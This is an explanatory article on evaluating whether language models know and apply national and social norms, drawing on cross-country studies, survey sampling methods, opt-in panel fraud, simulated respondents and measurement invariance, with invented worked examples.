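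The American studies tested whether models can rank scenarios within one society, which the four newer models also did well, but they couldn't test whether models know how societies differ. The same version of GPT-5 was tested in both an American study and the 90-society study. It was more accurate than 99% of Americans in the first, but in the second it was more accurate than only 55% of respondents in the average society and 5% in the society where it did worst. Claude Opus 4.6 did better in the 90-society study, at 82% on average and 17% at worst. The studies used different scenarios and scales, so GPT-5's results are only roughly comparable. Still, a good score for the United States is weak evidence that a model knows the norms of Ethiopia or Vietnam.

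### What happens when nobody names the country

Many users won't say where they live. Eriksson and colleagues therefore had the models rate the 150 scenarios with no society in the prompt, and compared each model's ratings with its own estimates for the 90 named societies. The closest match was the United States for three models and Australia for Claude, whose second-closest match was the United States.

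The model's answers matched its own picture of the United States, which differs from what Americans said in the survey. When the comparison used the survey averages, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies. Users in Ohio and Nairobi who name no country may therefore get the same answers, based on an inaccurate picture of the United States.

### Does writing in the local language help?

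Eriksson and colleagues replaced the English prompt with one in the language of the local survey for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. Correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12. Size ratios also rose, most for Claude, from 0.41 to 0.82.

Larger differences are an improvement only if they correspond to real ones. To check, the researchers prompted the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When Claude answered about each country in its own language, its size ratio rose from 0.41 to 0.80. But a measure of how much of the real differences it reproduced, on which 1 is perfect, rose only from 0.40 to 0.41, so the new differences were mostly unrelated to the real ones. GPT-5.4 and Gemini did somewhat better on this measure in the local languages, though by no more than the standard error.

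Comparing Algeria and Saudi Arabia is an even simpler check, because respondents in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Several countries share Arabic, so the language alone can't identify which one is meant. None of the four models reproduced the differences between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

This also weakens *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026), a study of moral judgements. The study tested GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, on 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study about whether acts such as divorce, tax cheating and political violence can be justified. The prompts used each country's survey languages and never named the country. The model's answers were closest to public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries, and they differed less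 between Western and non-Western countries than the survey answers did.

Some of that similarity comes from the scoring method. The researchers calculated each country's score from the model's answers in that country's survey languages, weighted by the number of interviews in each language. English supplies 86% of Kenya's score and all of Great Britain's, so the two scores could hardly differ, however well the model can predict Kenyans' views. The direction of the errors is also uncertain, because the researchers interpret negative deviations as a stricter model for one group of questions and as a more lenient model for another. The study measures the judgements a model states in a given language. It doesn't test whether the model can predict public opinion, and it doesn't collect any advice from the model.

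### Country labels and personas

Naming the country gives a model better information than language alone, but the wording around the name matters. A July 2026 comparison by Wedgwood and colleagues showed that asking a model to predict a country's answers usually works better than asking it to role-play or mentioning the user's country. Adding "I am from" and the country's name shifted GPT-5.4's answers by 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most of that shift was neither toward nor away from the answers of that country's respondents, and it brought the model hardly any closer to them. Changing the language without naming a country moved three of the four models' answers slightly away from those of people who speak that language.

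Even when prompted to predict the survey's answers, GPT-5.4 closed only about a fifth of the gap between those answers and its default ones. The gains were largest for religion and for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. They were small for Britain, Canada and the United States, and the models remained weak on trust in institutions. As with kissing and newspapers, the models did best on contrasts that people often discuss. Only the prediction prompts measure knowledge of public opinion, and none of the prompts elicits advice.

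*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, August 2026) examined the advice eight models gave in answer to 600 questions from an English-language forum about problems with friends, partners, relatives and colleagues. The researchers compared two ways of bringing in 12 other languages. In one, the model read and answered the question in the target language, and the researchers translated the reply into English. In the other, the model answered in English after being told to respond as a native speaker of that language.

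One user wrote about a boyfriend who always answers criticism with "I didn't mean to". Writing in Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested explaining that the feedback was meant to help the relationship. Answering in English as a "native Korean speaker", it suggested telling him he was avoiding responsibility. Across all the questions, the persona replies used more words about belonging and support but were less concrete and gave less help with planning.

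In a separate task, the models had to choose between three kinds of action.

| Action | Original English | Persona in English | Written in the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront the person | 34.1% | 32.3% | 28.8% |
| Try another approach, such as mediation or compromise | 52.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% |
| Withdraw | 13.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |

The persona's choices stayed closer to the English ones. The differences are modest but fairly stable, and the shift away from confrontation remained when Won and Hu kept only the questions with the most reliable translations. The shift needn't conflict with the small effect of language in the ten-country audit, because a reply can become less confrontational without becoming more collectivist.

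Won and Hu had no answers from real speakers of the 12 languages, so their results can't show whether the Korean reply or the persona's reply is closer to what Koreans would advise. The 90-society study measures models' knowledge of norms but not the advice they give.

### Telling knowledge from advice

A model may estimate a norm accurately but advise against it, or its advice may match a norm that it estimated wrongly. Suppose a tester asks three models to estimate what share of people would tell the eldest child to stay, and then collects the models' advice for users in two of the invented countries. In country A, 55% of people would tell the eldest child to stay. In country C, 25% would, and most would say to go.

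| Model | Estimate for A | Estimate for C | Advice in A | Advice in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54% | 26% | Stay | Go |
| Second | 54% | 26% | Go | Go |
| Third | 40% | 40% | Stay | Stay |

A test that scored only the advice in country A would give the first and third models full marks for majority match and the second model zero. But the second model has accurate information about both countries, while the third misses the difference between them and matches country A's majority by luck.

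Arif and colleagues' results suggest how often advice might match local custom by luck. They tested three fairly small models against country profiles rather than a survey. When the prompt named no country, 40% to 52% of the written advice matched the custom of the country the researchers had in mind. The match rate was 22 to 26 percentage points higher for five English-speaking countries than for the rest. Naming the country cut that gap to 7 to 9 points. An Australian may therefore get advice that fits local custom only because the model's defaults happen to fit it.

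The same experiments show that a model can contain the right information about a country and still follow a false statement in the prompt. Arif and colleagues added a false custom to some prompts, for example that people in Indonesia open presents as soon as they receive them. The share of advice matching the real custom fell to between 16% and 43%. When the researchers internally blocked two of the models from using the false sentence while writing their replies, the share rose from 18.0% to 58.0% in one and from 14.2% to 66.5% in the other. The first model's 58.0% was almost the same as its share when the prompt had named the country and stated no custom.

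That deference makes it harder to interpret a test that states the real norm and checks whether the advice changes. In these experiments, naming the country and stating its real custom raised the match rate above 92% for all three models. The models may have lacked that information, but they also followed false customs, so they could equally be following whatever custom the prompt states. A tester should therefore try both true and false customs. A model that follows the true one but not the false one is probably checking the claim against what it learned in training.

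The most direct evidence on everyday advice would come from giving one model the same dilemma several times, changing only the country. The tester would collect the model's estimate of local opinion and its advice in separate conversations, so that neither affects the other. If the estimates follow the survey while the advice stays the same, the model can estimate local norms but doesn't apply them in its advice. If the advice matches the survey in one country but neither the advice nor the estimate changes for the next, the match was probably a coincidence.

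The reply may also show that a model took the norm into account. For example, the second model might recommend that the eldest child in country A take the job, but mention that many people there would expect them to stay. If it recommends the job without mentioning what others would think, the tester can tell only from its separate estimate whether the model can identify the norm.

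## When does a sample speak for a country?

In the invented survey, 55% of the 1,000 respondents favored staying. That figure can represent a whole country only if the researchers could reach all kinds of people, chose among them fairly, got most of them to answer, and corrected for those who didn't.

Coverage fails when part of the target population has no chance of entering the sample. An online survey misses adults without internet access, and a survey of home addresses misses people in prisons and hospitals. Even a survey that could reach every adult living in the country would leave out the eldest children who have gone abroad, and they may see this dilemma differently from those who stayed.

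In a probability sample, every member of the target population has a known, non-zero chance of being selected from the list. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) describes how the organisation picks US home addresses at random and invites people by post, so nobody can volunteer to join.

A randomly selected sample can still misrepresent a country because some people don't answer. An eldest child who spends every evening nursing a father may have no time for a questionnaire, and if people like that refuse more often than others, the survey will understate their views. In Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023), three panels recruited at random all overestimated turnout in the 2020 American election by 8 or 9 points, because people who join survey panels are also more likely to vote.

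Weighting corrects for some of these gaps. In post-stratification, the analyst sorts respondents into groups whose true sizes appear in a census, finds the share choosing an option within each group, and combines the groups in their census proportions:

p = Σ W_g p_g

where W_g is group g's share of the population and p_g is the share of its respondents who chose the option. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 respondents are over 50 and 400 are younger, but the census shows an even split. If 65% of the older respondents and 40% of the younger ones say to stay, the plain count is 55%, and the post-stratified figure is 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 40 = 52.5%. This corrects the age balance. It does nothing about a difference between the young people who answered and the young people who didn't.

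### When the majority is unknown

Even a perfectly run random sample differs from the population by luck. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p among n respondents is

margin = 1.96 × √[D × p(1 − p) / n]

D is the design effect, which measures how much weighting and the sampling method increase the variance compared with a simple random sample of the same size. If 55% of 1,000 respondents give an answer and D = 1, the margin of error is 3.1 points. With D = 1.5, it is 3.8 points. For the same percentage in a subgroup of 80 people with D = 1, it is 10.9 points.

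In the full sample, the range is about 52% to 58%, or 51% to 59% with the larger design effect, so most people in the country would probably say to stay. In the subgroup, the range is 44% to 66%, which is too wide to show whether a majority agrees. The post-stratified estimate of 52.5% also leaves this uncertain, because its margin of error is about three points. To establish a majority of 52%, researchers would need a simple random sample of about 2,400 people.

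A test that uses majority match only needs to identify the most popular option, which is often easier than estimating each option's share. In the subgroup of 80, 55% chose staying and 30% chose going and sending money, a lead of 25 points. The margin of error on that lead is about 19 points, so staying is probably the most popular answer, though its true share may be less than half.

The formula accounts only for chance differences between random samples. It leaves out errors from coverage, refusals and badly worded questions. It has no firm basis for a sample of volunteers, because nobody knows each person's chance of taking part.

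For small groups, analysts often use a multilevel model, which combines a group's own answers with a prediction based on similar groups. In simplified form,

estimate = w × (group's own share) + (1 − w) × (predicted share), with w = V / (V + N)

N is the sampling variance of the group's own share, and V is the variance of true group shares around their predictions. Suppose 80 respondents live in one remote province and 70% of them say to stay, but the share predicted from their ages, education and the answers from other provinces is 55%. If provinces typically differ from such predictions by 5 points, then w, the weight on the province's own share, is about 0.45 and the estimate is 62%. With 800 respondents from the province, the estimate would be 68%. The analyst can make such an estimate for every combination of province, age and education, then add them up in census proportions. This method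 is called multilevel regression and post-stratification.

The smaller a group is, the more a model's estimate for it depends on other people's answers. This usually reduces error, but it makes an unusual group look more typical than it is. A benchmark meant to show whether an assistant serves a small minority should therefore report how many members of that minority answered the survey.

### The best score a perfect model could get

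Sampling noise also limits the score of a model that matches the population's true views. Suppose 52% of a country favours the first of two options. About one in ten surveys of 1,000 respondents would put the second option ahead, and majority match would then count the model's correct answer as wrong. With 80 respondents, about one in three surveys would do so.

Distances have a similar limit, because a small survey adds random error just as a small number of runs does. A model that reproduces the true 55/30/15 split exactly will still differ from a survey of 80 people by an average total variation distance of about 0.06.

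For correlations across countries, the highest score a perfect model could expect is

r_max = √[V / (V + N)]

where V is now the variance of the countries' true shares and N is the average sampling variance. If the true shares have a standard deviation of 10 points and each country has 80 respondents, the ceiling is 0.87. If they have a standard deviation of only 3 points, it drops to 0.47, so a model with a correlation of 0.45 would be nearly perfect.

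Testers can estimate how much sampling noise limits a model's score by splitting the respondents in half at random and comparing the halves. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) did this with 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey. The two halves' country averages correlated at 0.98 on the typical question, so sampling noise could hardly explain a poor score there.

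### How accurate are opt-in panels?

Probability samples are slow and expensive, so many researchers buy answers from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys. The company that runs the panel fills quotas, such as a set number of women under 30, until the sample resembles the country on a few characteristics. Researchers also use crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks on sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk or Prolific, and often recruit them without quotas. Students are cheaper still. In the Global Study of Everyday Norms, Eriksson and colleagues found that students' averages correlated at 0.98 with the full sample's, but this is weak evidence about their parents' generation because most of the full sample were students.

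Pew's comparison of survey panels shows how much error quotas leave uncorrected. In 2021, its researchers gave the same questionnaire to about 30,000 Americans, drawn from three randomly recruited panels and three opt-in samples. They weighted all six the same way and checked the results against government statistics on subjects such as voting, health and work.

| Average error, in percentage points | Panels recruited at random | Opt-in samples |
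|---|---|---|
| All adults | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Adults aged 18 to 29 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Hispanic adults | 3.6 | 10.8 |

An error of 5.8 points could turn 49% into 55%. The errors are also largest for young adults, who matter most here because they are the most likely to be deciding whether to leave their parents for a job abroad.

The benchmarks were facts, such as whether someone had voted, so errors on opinions might be larger or smaller. Opt-in samples aren't always worse than random ones. Two of the three opt-in samples came within a point of the true turnout, while all the random panels missed it badly. Pew's methodologists also accept that the two kinds of sample can give similar results when measuring what adults as a whole think about something like a president's performance.

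Much of the error comes from bogus respondents, who click through surveys for the reward without trying to answer truthfully. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes a test in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. It also reports that 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth in an opt-in poll that made headlines, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to a random sample.

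Bogus answers matter most for rare views, but they can also make an ordinary majority look smaller. If 18% of respondents chose among the three options at random, a true 55% for staying would appear as 51%, and a true 15% for leaving it to the siblings would appear as 18%.

The 18% is realistic. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) surveyed 11,114 Americans from an opt-in marketplace in November 2024 and included four trap questions, such as whether respondents used a social network that doesn't exist and whether they had visited the International Space Station. Eighteen per cent said yes to at least one. Mercer then compared three ways of removing bad respondents: the trap questions, a commercial service that tests people before the survey, and matching names and addresses to a national voter file.

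| | No screening | Trap questions | Commercial service | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents left | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average advantage of the option shown first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

Matching to the voter file made the sample worse because half the respondents refused to give their name and address, and most of those who refused seem to have been genuine respondents.

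The order effect is a problem for an answer key. If 55% of unscreened respondents chose staying when it was listed first, an effect of average size would reduce that to 48% when it was listed last. Shuffling the options for each respondent stops one option from getting all the benefit of being first, but the careless answers remain in the data.

The last row of the table shows that a correct total doesn't prove a sample is good. Trump won the election by about two points. Harris's supporters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents, but bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner. These errors partly cancelled out, so removing the bogus respondents made the estimate less accurate. A tester who checks an opt-in sample against only one known result could also mistake offsetting errors for accuracy.

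A large sample can still misrepresent a country. *The Quiet Revival*, a 2025 report from the Bible Society, claimed that the share of people in England and Wales who went to church monthly had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12%. YouGov collected the data from an opt-in panel, and the later sample included 13,146 adults, according to Lamb's report for CNN. A simple random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. But according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* (2026), YouGov later found enough fraudulent respondents to shift the main result by a few points, and the Bible Society withdrew the report. The survey set quotas for young people in each ethnic group, and YouGov explained that fraud does more damage where genuine respondents are scarce.

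NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026) gives results from the British Social Attitudes survey, which picks addresses at random. Weekly attendance at Christian services fell from 8% of adults in 2018 to 5% in 2025. That sample had 4,468 people, about a third as many as YouGov's.

Weighting can't correct for respondents who lie about who they are. If someone pretends to be 22 to qualify for a survey, the analyst may give that person's answers extra weight to make up for a shortage of young people. Pew Research Center said in a 2022 presentation that statistical models have the same problem, because they too rely on respondents' descriptions of themselves.

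### Answers written by AI

Respondents can also have a chatbot answer for them. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of participants from a popular research platform reported using a language model to help answer open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory repeatedly saw signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions, including an answer that began "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

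Rates of suspected AI use depend heavily on where researchers recruit. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and recorded their keystrokes, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They suspected that under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk used AI for at least one written answer. When they asked one Prolific group not to use AI, nobody in it appeared to. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but made the answers worse. Each group had only about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions.

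Other evidence seems far more reassuring. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool, which outside researchers can't inspect.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who use a chatbot for some answers from programs that complete surveys on their own. This resolves most of the conflict between the reported rates of AI use, because the high rates are for people using chatbots and the low ones are for programs. Sean Westwood, a political scientist, had shown in 2025 that a program could complete a survey convincingly. Rothschild and colleagues argue that it would also have to keep up a believable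 account on a panel for months, which nobody has demonstrated. Their distinction is sound, although they have a stake in the question, since one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

A person who answers with a chatbot's help is the greater worry for a survey benchmark. Suppose 30% of respondents paste the eldest child's dilemma into an assistant that always recommends going and sending money, and they copy its choice. The other 70% split 55/30/15 as before. The survey would then show 38.5% for staying, 51% for going and sending money, and 10.5% for leaving it to the siblings. The majority answer would change from staying to going and sending money, and the assistant's total variation distance would fall from 0.70 to 0.49 because the survey data would include its own advice.

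These estimates of chatbot use come from written answers, and respondents have less reason to ask a chatbot for help when they only have to tick one of three boxes. The risk of chatbot-written answers is highest for the questions that would reveal most about advice, such as what respondents would tell a friend and why. Random recruitment reduces the incentive to use AI. Pew's methodologists calculate that someone running five fake accounts on opt-in panels could in theory earn $30,000 a month, while a member of Pew's own panel who let AI answer the surveys would earn about $22.

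### Could simulated respondents replace people?

If chatbots are already answering surveys, researchers might be tempted to replace human respondents with a language model. They would describe a person to the model, for example a 60-year-old woman with a secondary education, and ask it to answer as she would. Repeating this for 1,000 invented people takes minutes.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics as the respondent. On ten questions from the General Social Survey, an American study, the table predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly, and no model did better. On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while the models were right 17% to 25% of the time when they had to give a single answer.

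An answer key needs only the totals, so the models don't have to guess individuals correctly. They predicted totals much better than individual answers, especially when Chen and colleagues asked for a probability for each option instead of one answer. But they made groups look far too different from each other. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks and up to 67% in the simulated answers. An answer key built this way for young people or for conservatives would greatly exaggerate how they differ from other groups. The more capable models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

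Simulated country averages were also inaccurate. Wang had two small open models simulate European Social Survey respondents on 42 questions, then compared the results with an estimate that used no language model, the average of each country's neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.180 for the better model and 0.056 for the neighbour average, which was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. The models also ranked countries backwards on 11 questions. On ten of these, a higher number meant less of what the question asked about, and the prompt hadn't explained the scale. Naming both ends of the scale in words mostly fixed the ranking.

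A larger set of models gave a similar result. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) had 37 models imitate Lithuanian employees who had filled in a 68-item work questionnaire. The score combined several properties of the data, such as which answers go together. The best model scored 0.81, a purely statistical simulation based on other employees scored 0.82, and the real answers of the imitated employees scored 0.89.

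All these alternatives needed real survey data. A new question has no answers from neighbouring countries to average, so a simulation may still be the best guess available. It could also help researchers find confusing wording before they pay for fieldwork. But they would still have to survey people to find out whether the guess was right.

Using simulated answers to grade advice is also circular, because it measures how well two models agree. Suppose a model inclined towards going and sending money simulates the 1,000 respondents, and 10% choose staying, 80% choose going and sending money, and 10% choose leaving it to the siblings. A model that always recommends going and sending money is 0.20 away from these answers, compared with 0.70 from the real ones. Using a different company's model to simulate the respondents would help only if the two models made different mistakes, but Strimling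 and colleagues found that models' errors about everyday norms tend to be the same.

### Comparing one country with another

A benchmark that covers several countries needs a good sample in each, and the answers must mean the same thing everywhere. Translation can change a question. Rendering "eldest child" in Mandarin as *zhǎngzǐ*, for example, would make it a question about an eldest son. To catch such errors, survey teams usually have two people translate a questionnaire independently and reconcile the versions, or have someone translate it back to see what has changed. Even an accurate translation can describe a different situation in another country. Leaving siblings to look after the parents is a realistic option where families are large, but an odd one where most people are only children, and "regular support" means something different in a country with generous pensions.

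People also use answer scales differently. Some tend to agree with any statement, a habit called acquiescence, and Pew's researchers avoid agree/disagree questions partly for this reason. If acquiescence is more common in one country, its people will seem more devoted to family duty when the statement is that children should put their parents first, and less devoted when it is that children should put their own lives first. Researchers can detect this by giving each version to half the sample.

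Other respondents prefer the ends of the scale. Suppose that in two countries 60% of people agree with a statement and 40% disagree. In one, they choose 4 and 2 on a five-point scale, and the average is 3.2. In the other, they choose 5 and 1, and the average is 3.4. Opinion is split the same way in both countries, but a score based on averages would show a difference. When a questionnaire covers many values, analysts can subtract each person's average rating from all of that person's answers, which leaves only the relative importance of each value. They can't do this with a single item.

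Respondents may also compare themselves with their neighbours. A man who phones his mother once a week might call himself a devoted son where most people phone once a month, but a neglectful one where most phone every day. A survey could then find the same average devotion in two countries with very different habits. Questions about a concrete dilemma are less vulnerable to this problem because everyone judges the same described behaviour.

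Each of these problems can break measurement invariance, which has three levels. Researchers test for it with several items meant to reflect one underlying attitude. For example, three items about caring for parents, sending them money and obeying them might measure a sense of family duty.

Configural invariance means that the same items belong together in every country. It fails if obeying parents goes with the other two items in one country but with religious belief in another. Metric invariance also requires that a given increase in the sense of family duty raises the answers by the same amount in every country. Scalar invariance also requires that people with the same sense of family duty give the same answers on average, wherever they live.

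The next table shows one of the items on a five-point scale. The researchers can't observe the sense of duty directly, but we'll assume it runs from 0 to 10.

| Country | Answer of a person with duty 2 | Answer of a person with duty 6 |
|---|---|---|
| D | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| E | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| F | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Countries D and E have metric but not scalar invariance. People in D and E with the same sense of duty give answers half a point apart, so comparing the two countries' averages would be misleading. Comparing the gap between young and old in D with the same gap in E would still be fair, because a four-point difference in duty changes the answer by two points in both countries. In F, that difference changes the answer by only one point, so F's age gap can't be fairly compared with the gap in D or E.

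Any benchmark that compares country averages, including the ten-country audit, requires scalar invariance. So does the claim that a model's answers are further from Nigerians' answers than from Germans'. A test that covers only one country does not require it.

Wightman and colleagues report that Alemán and Woods (2016) cautioned that the value orientations in the World Values Survey lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. That would rule out meaningful comparisons of these orientations across much of the world. The evidence is better for the value portraits in the European Social Survey, for which Wightman and colleagues cite two studies, from 2008 and 2011, that found metric invariance. Metric invariance is enough to compare how values relate to age or income across countries, but not to compare averages. European countries are also more alike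 than countries worldwide, so invariance was easier to achieve among them.

These findings concern scales built from several items, but most survey benchmarks use a single anchor item for each piece of advice, and the usual tests require more than one. Researchers could at least ask a few dozen people in each country how they understood the question and why they chose their answer. If respondents in one country assume that the eldest child is a son and respondents in another don't, the shares aren't comparable, however large the samples.

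### Old surveys and memorised results

A benchmark that used the World Values Survey's 2017–2022 wave in late 2026 compared new models' responses with survey answers that were four to nine years old. A mismatch could mean that the model is wrong or that the country has changed since the survey.

Spreading fieldwork over five years also makes countries harder to compare. According to NatCen, 20% of British Christians attended a weekly service in 2018, but 12% did in 2021, during the pandemic. If researchers had surveyed one country in 2018 and another in 2021, they could have mistaken the effect of the pandemic for a cultural difference.

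Models may also have memorised an old survey's results. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked for this by asking models to recite the questionnaire. The models reproduced at most 4.7% of the items word for word, and those that recited more didn't get better scores. But the Lithuanian survey had 263 respondents and came from a master's thesis, while thousands of publications discuss the World Values Survey. A model that can't quote a question could also still have learned how most people in a country answered it.

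New questions make a better test. Researchers could ask the same sample about the eldest child's dilemma and a well-known survey item, keep the results private, and have models predict both. If a model is within two points on the well-known item but 15 points off on the dilemma, it may have memorised the published figure, or the dilemma may just be harder to predict. Several unpublished questions, including close rewordings of published ones, would help separate these explanations.

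## How much do people in one country disagree?

The national figure of 55% saying the eldest child should stay may be accurate without describing any part of the country well. This can happen if half the adults live in rural areas, half live in cities, and the two groups answer differently.

| Group | Stay | Go and send money | Leave it to the siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural adults | 70% | 18% | 12% |
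| Urban adults | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Whole country | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Most adults in the country say to stay, but only 40% of urban adults do, slightly fewer than the 42% who say to go and send money. A model that always recommends staying is therefore much closer to the national answers than one that always recommends going and sending money, but slightly farther from the urban answers. Its total variation distance is 0.45 from the whole country, 0.30 from rural adults and 0.60 from urban adults, compared with 0.70, 0.82 and 0.58 for the other model.

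### The share of variation between countries

Disagreement among people who live in the same country is called within-country heterogeneity. To compare it with the differences between countries, researchers use the intraclass correlation:

ICC = B / (B + W)

B is the variance of the country averages, and W is the average variance of people's answers around their own country's average. The ICC is 0 if every country has the same average, and 1 if countries differ but everyone within a country gives the same answer.

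In the three invented countries from earlier sections, 55%, 40% and 25% of people say to stay. If "stay" counts as 1 and any other answer as 0, the variance within a country is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say to stay. This gives 0.2475, 0.24 and 0.1875, or 0.225 on average. The variance of the three country averages is 0.015. The ICC is 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.225), or about 6%.

The ICC is small because a person's country does little to predict that person's answer, even though most people in country A say the eldest child should stay and three-quarters of people in country C say something else. Someone guessing whether a random person from the three countries would say "stay" could be right 60% of the time by always guessing no. Knowing the person's country would raise that only to 63%. By the same formula, the divide between rural and urban adults accounts for 9% of the variation within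 the first country, more than nationality does across the three.

*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries to the International Social Survey Programme, in which national research institutes ask a common set of questions. Respondents said how worried they were that AI and other machines would take over many human jobs, and how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car or being operated on by a robot. Differences between countries accounted for about 5 to 7% of the variation in these attitudes, and differences among people in the same country accounted for more than 93%.

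The share of adults worried about jobs ranged from roughly 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines, so a benchmark that used each country's majority answer as its key would count different answers as correct in the two countries. Bautista and colleagues estimated the intraclass correlation (ICC) with a logistic model, and the usual formula for such models sets the variance within countries at π²/3, or about 3.29. With an average of 60% and an ICC of 6%, about 70% of adults would be worried in a country one standard deviation above the average, and about 49% in a country one standard deviation below.

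These questions are about attitudes to AI, and disagreement about family duty may be larger or smaller. The interviews also ran from late 2022 to early 2026, while AI was changing quickly, so some of the differences between countries may come from when people were interviewed.

### The dispute over national culture

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People almost everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence. The study used three datasets that measured values in different ways: one covering students and teachers in 67 countries, one with representative samples from 19 European countries, and one with representative samples from 62 countries worldwide. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that the evidence refuted strong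 claims that culture determines values.

Fischer and Schwartz found that only conformity values showed the pattern they would expect if people in a country shared a culture. The eldest child's dilemma is partly about conformity, since the family and neighbours may expect the child to stay. Countries might therefore differ more on this dilemma than on most questions about values.

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On "Nationology"*, defended nations as units of analysis. They argued that culture is collective by definition, so differences between individuals are the wrong thing to measure. Averaging many people's answers removes random noise and leaves the nation's central tendency, which they compared to a gravitational field that pulls individuals towards it. Subcultures also exert a pull. In Wightman and colleagues' summary of the argument, the nation has a stronger effect than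 either religions that span many countries or demographic differences within countries.

Some of the variation within a country is noise from people who misread the question or would answer differently tomorrow. If half the variation within countries were noise, removing it would raise an ICC of 6% to about 11%. Country averages can also be very reliable even when individual answers vary widely. With an ICC of 6% and 1,000 respondents per country, sampling noise makes up less than 2% of the variance in the country averages, so another survey would put the countries in nearly the same order.

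However, averaging removes real disagreement along with the noise. The 45% who didn't say "stay" include people who thought about the question and reached a different answer. Akaliyski and colleagues make a good case for using national averages to compare nations, but everyday advice goes to one person at a time, so the low ICC matters more for evaluating it.

### Country and social background in Europe

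*People Are Not Just Their Countries*, published in August 2026, examined whether language models are closer to some Europeans than to others, and whether country or social background explains the difference. Wightman and colleagues put value questions from the European Social Survey to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. They asked each question 20 times, in English, and used the model's most common answer. They then compared it with the answers of all 50,116 respondents in 30 countries, one respondent at a time:

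alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

If a respondent chooses 5 on a five-point scale and the model chooses 3, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Each person's alignment with a model is the average over the questions that all ten models answered.

Average alignment ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 across models. The two highest scorers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to answer near the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer, so the ranking is weak evidence of whose values the models share. The differences between groups of people are more informative, and they remained stable when the researchers allowed for variation in the models' answers.

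The researchers considered 15 social variables: gender, generation, ethnic majority status, immigration background, education, income, feelings about household income, financial difficulties in childhood, main activity, occupation, religious denomination, religiosity, political interest, type of area and time online. The table gives some of the gaps, averaged over the ten models.

| Groups compared | Gap in alignment |
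|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants and the least aligned denominations | 0.051 |
| Most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

The models were closer to people who were richer, better educated or less religious. Among religious groups, Muslims were the least aligned with the models. People living on farms or in the open country were closer to the models than people in any other type of area, but alignment did not change steadily from city to countryside. The rural and urban groups in the invented example are therefore a poor guide to which Europeans the models resemble.

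Countries could differ simply because some have more graduates or more religious people. To test this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the social make-up of the whole sample, giving more weight to people who were unusual for their country but typical of the wider sample. The standard deviation of the country averages fell by only 1% to 15%, depending on the model, which suggests that social make-up explains little of the gaps between countries. However, the reweighting left noticeable differences in religion, and it couldn't correct for anything the survey didn't measure.

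The researchers also tested how well they could predict a person's alignment from country, from social background and from both.

| Information used | Variation in alignment explained |
|---|---|
| Country alone | 7.3% to 27.8%, and 15% to 22% for most models |
| All 15 social variables | No more than about the same as country |
| Country and social variables together | 27.8% to 42.8% |

Country and social background together predicted how close people's answers were to a model's much better than either did alone, so the two capture different things. Allowing the variables to interact improved the predictions only moderately, which suggests that the same social divisions matter in much the same way across Europe. But at least 57% of the variation remained unexplained for every model, so two people of the same age, religion, income and country can still differ a great deal on this measure.

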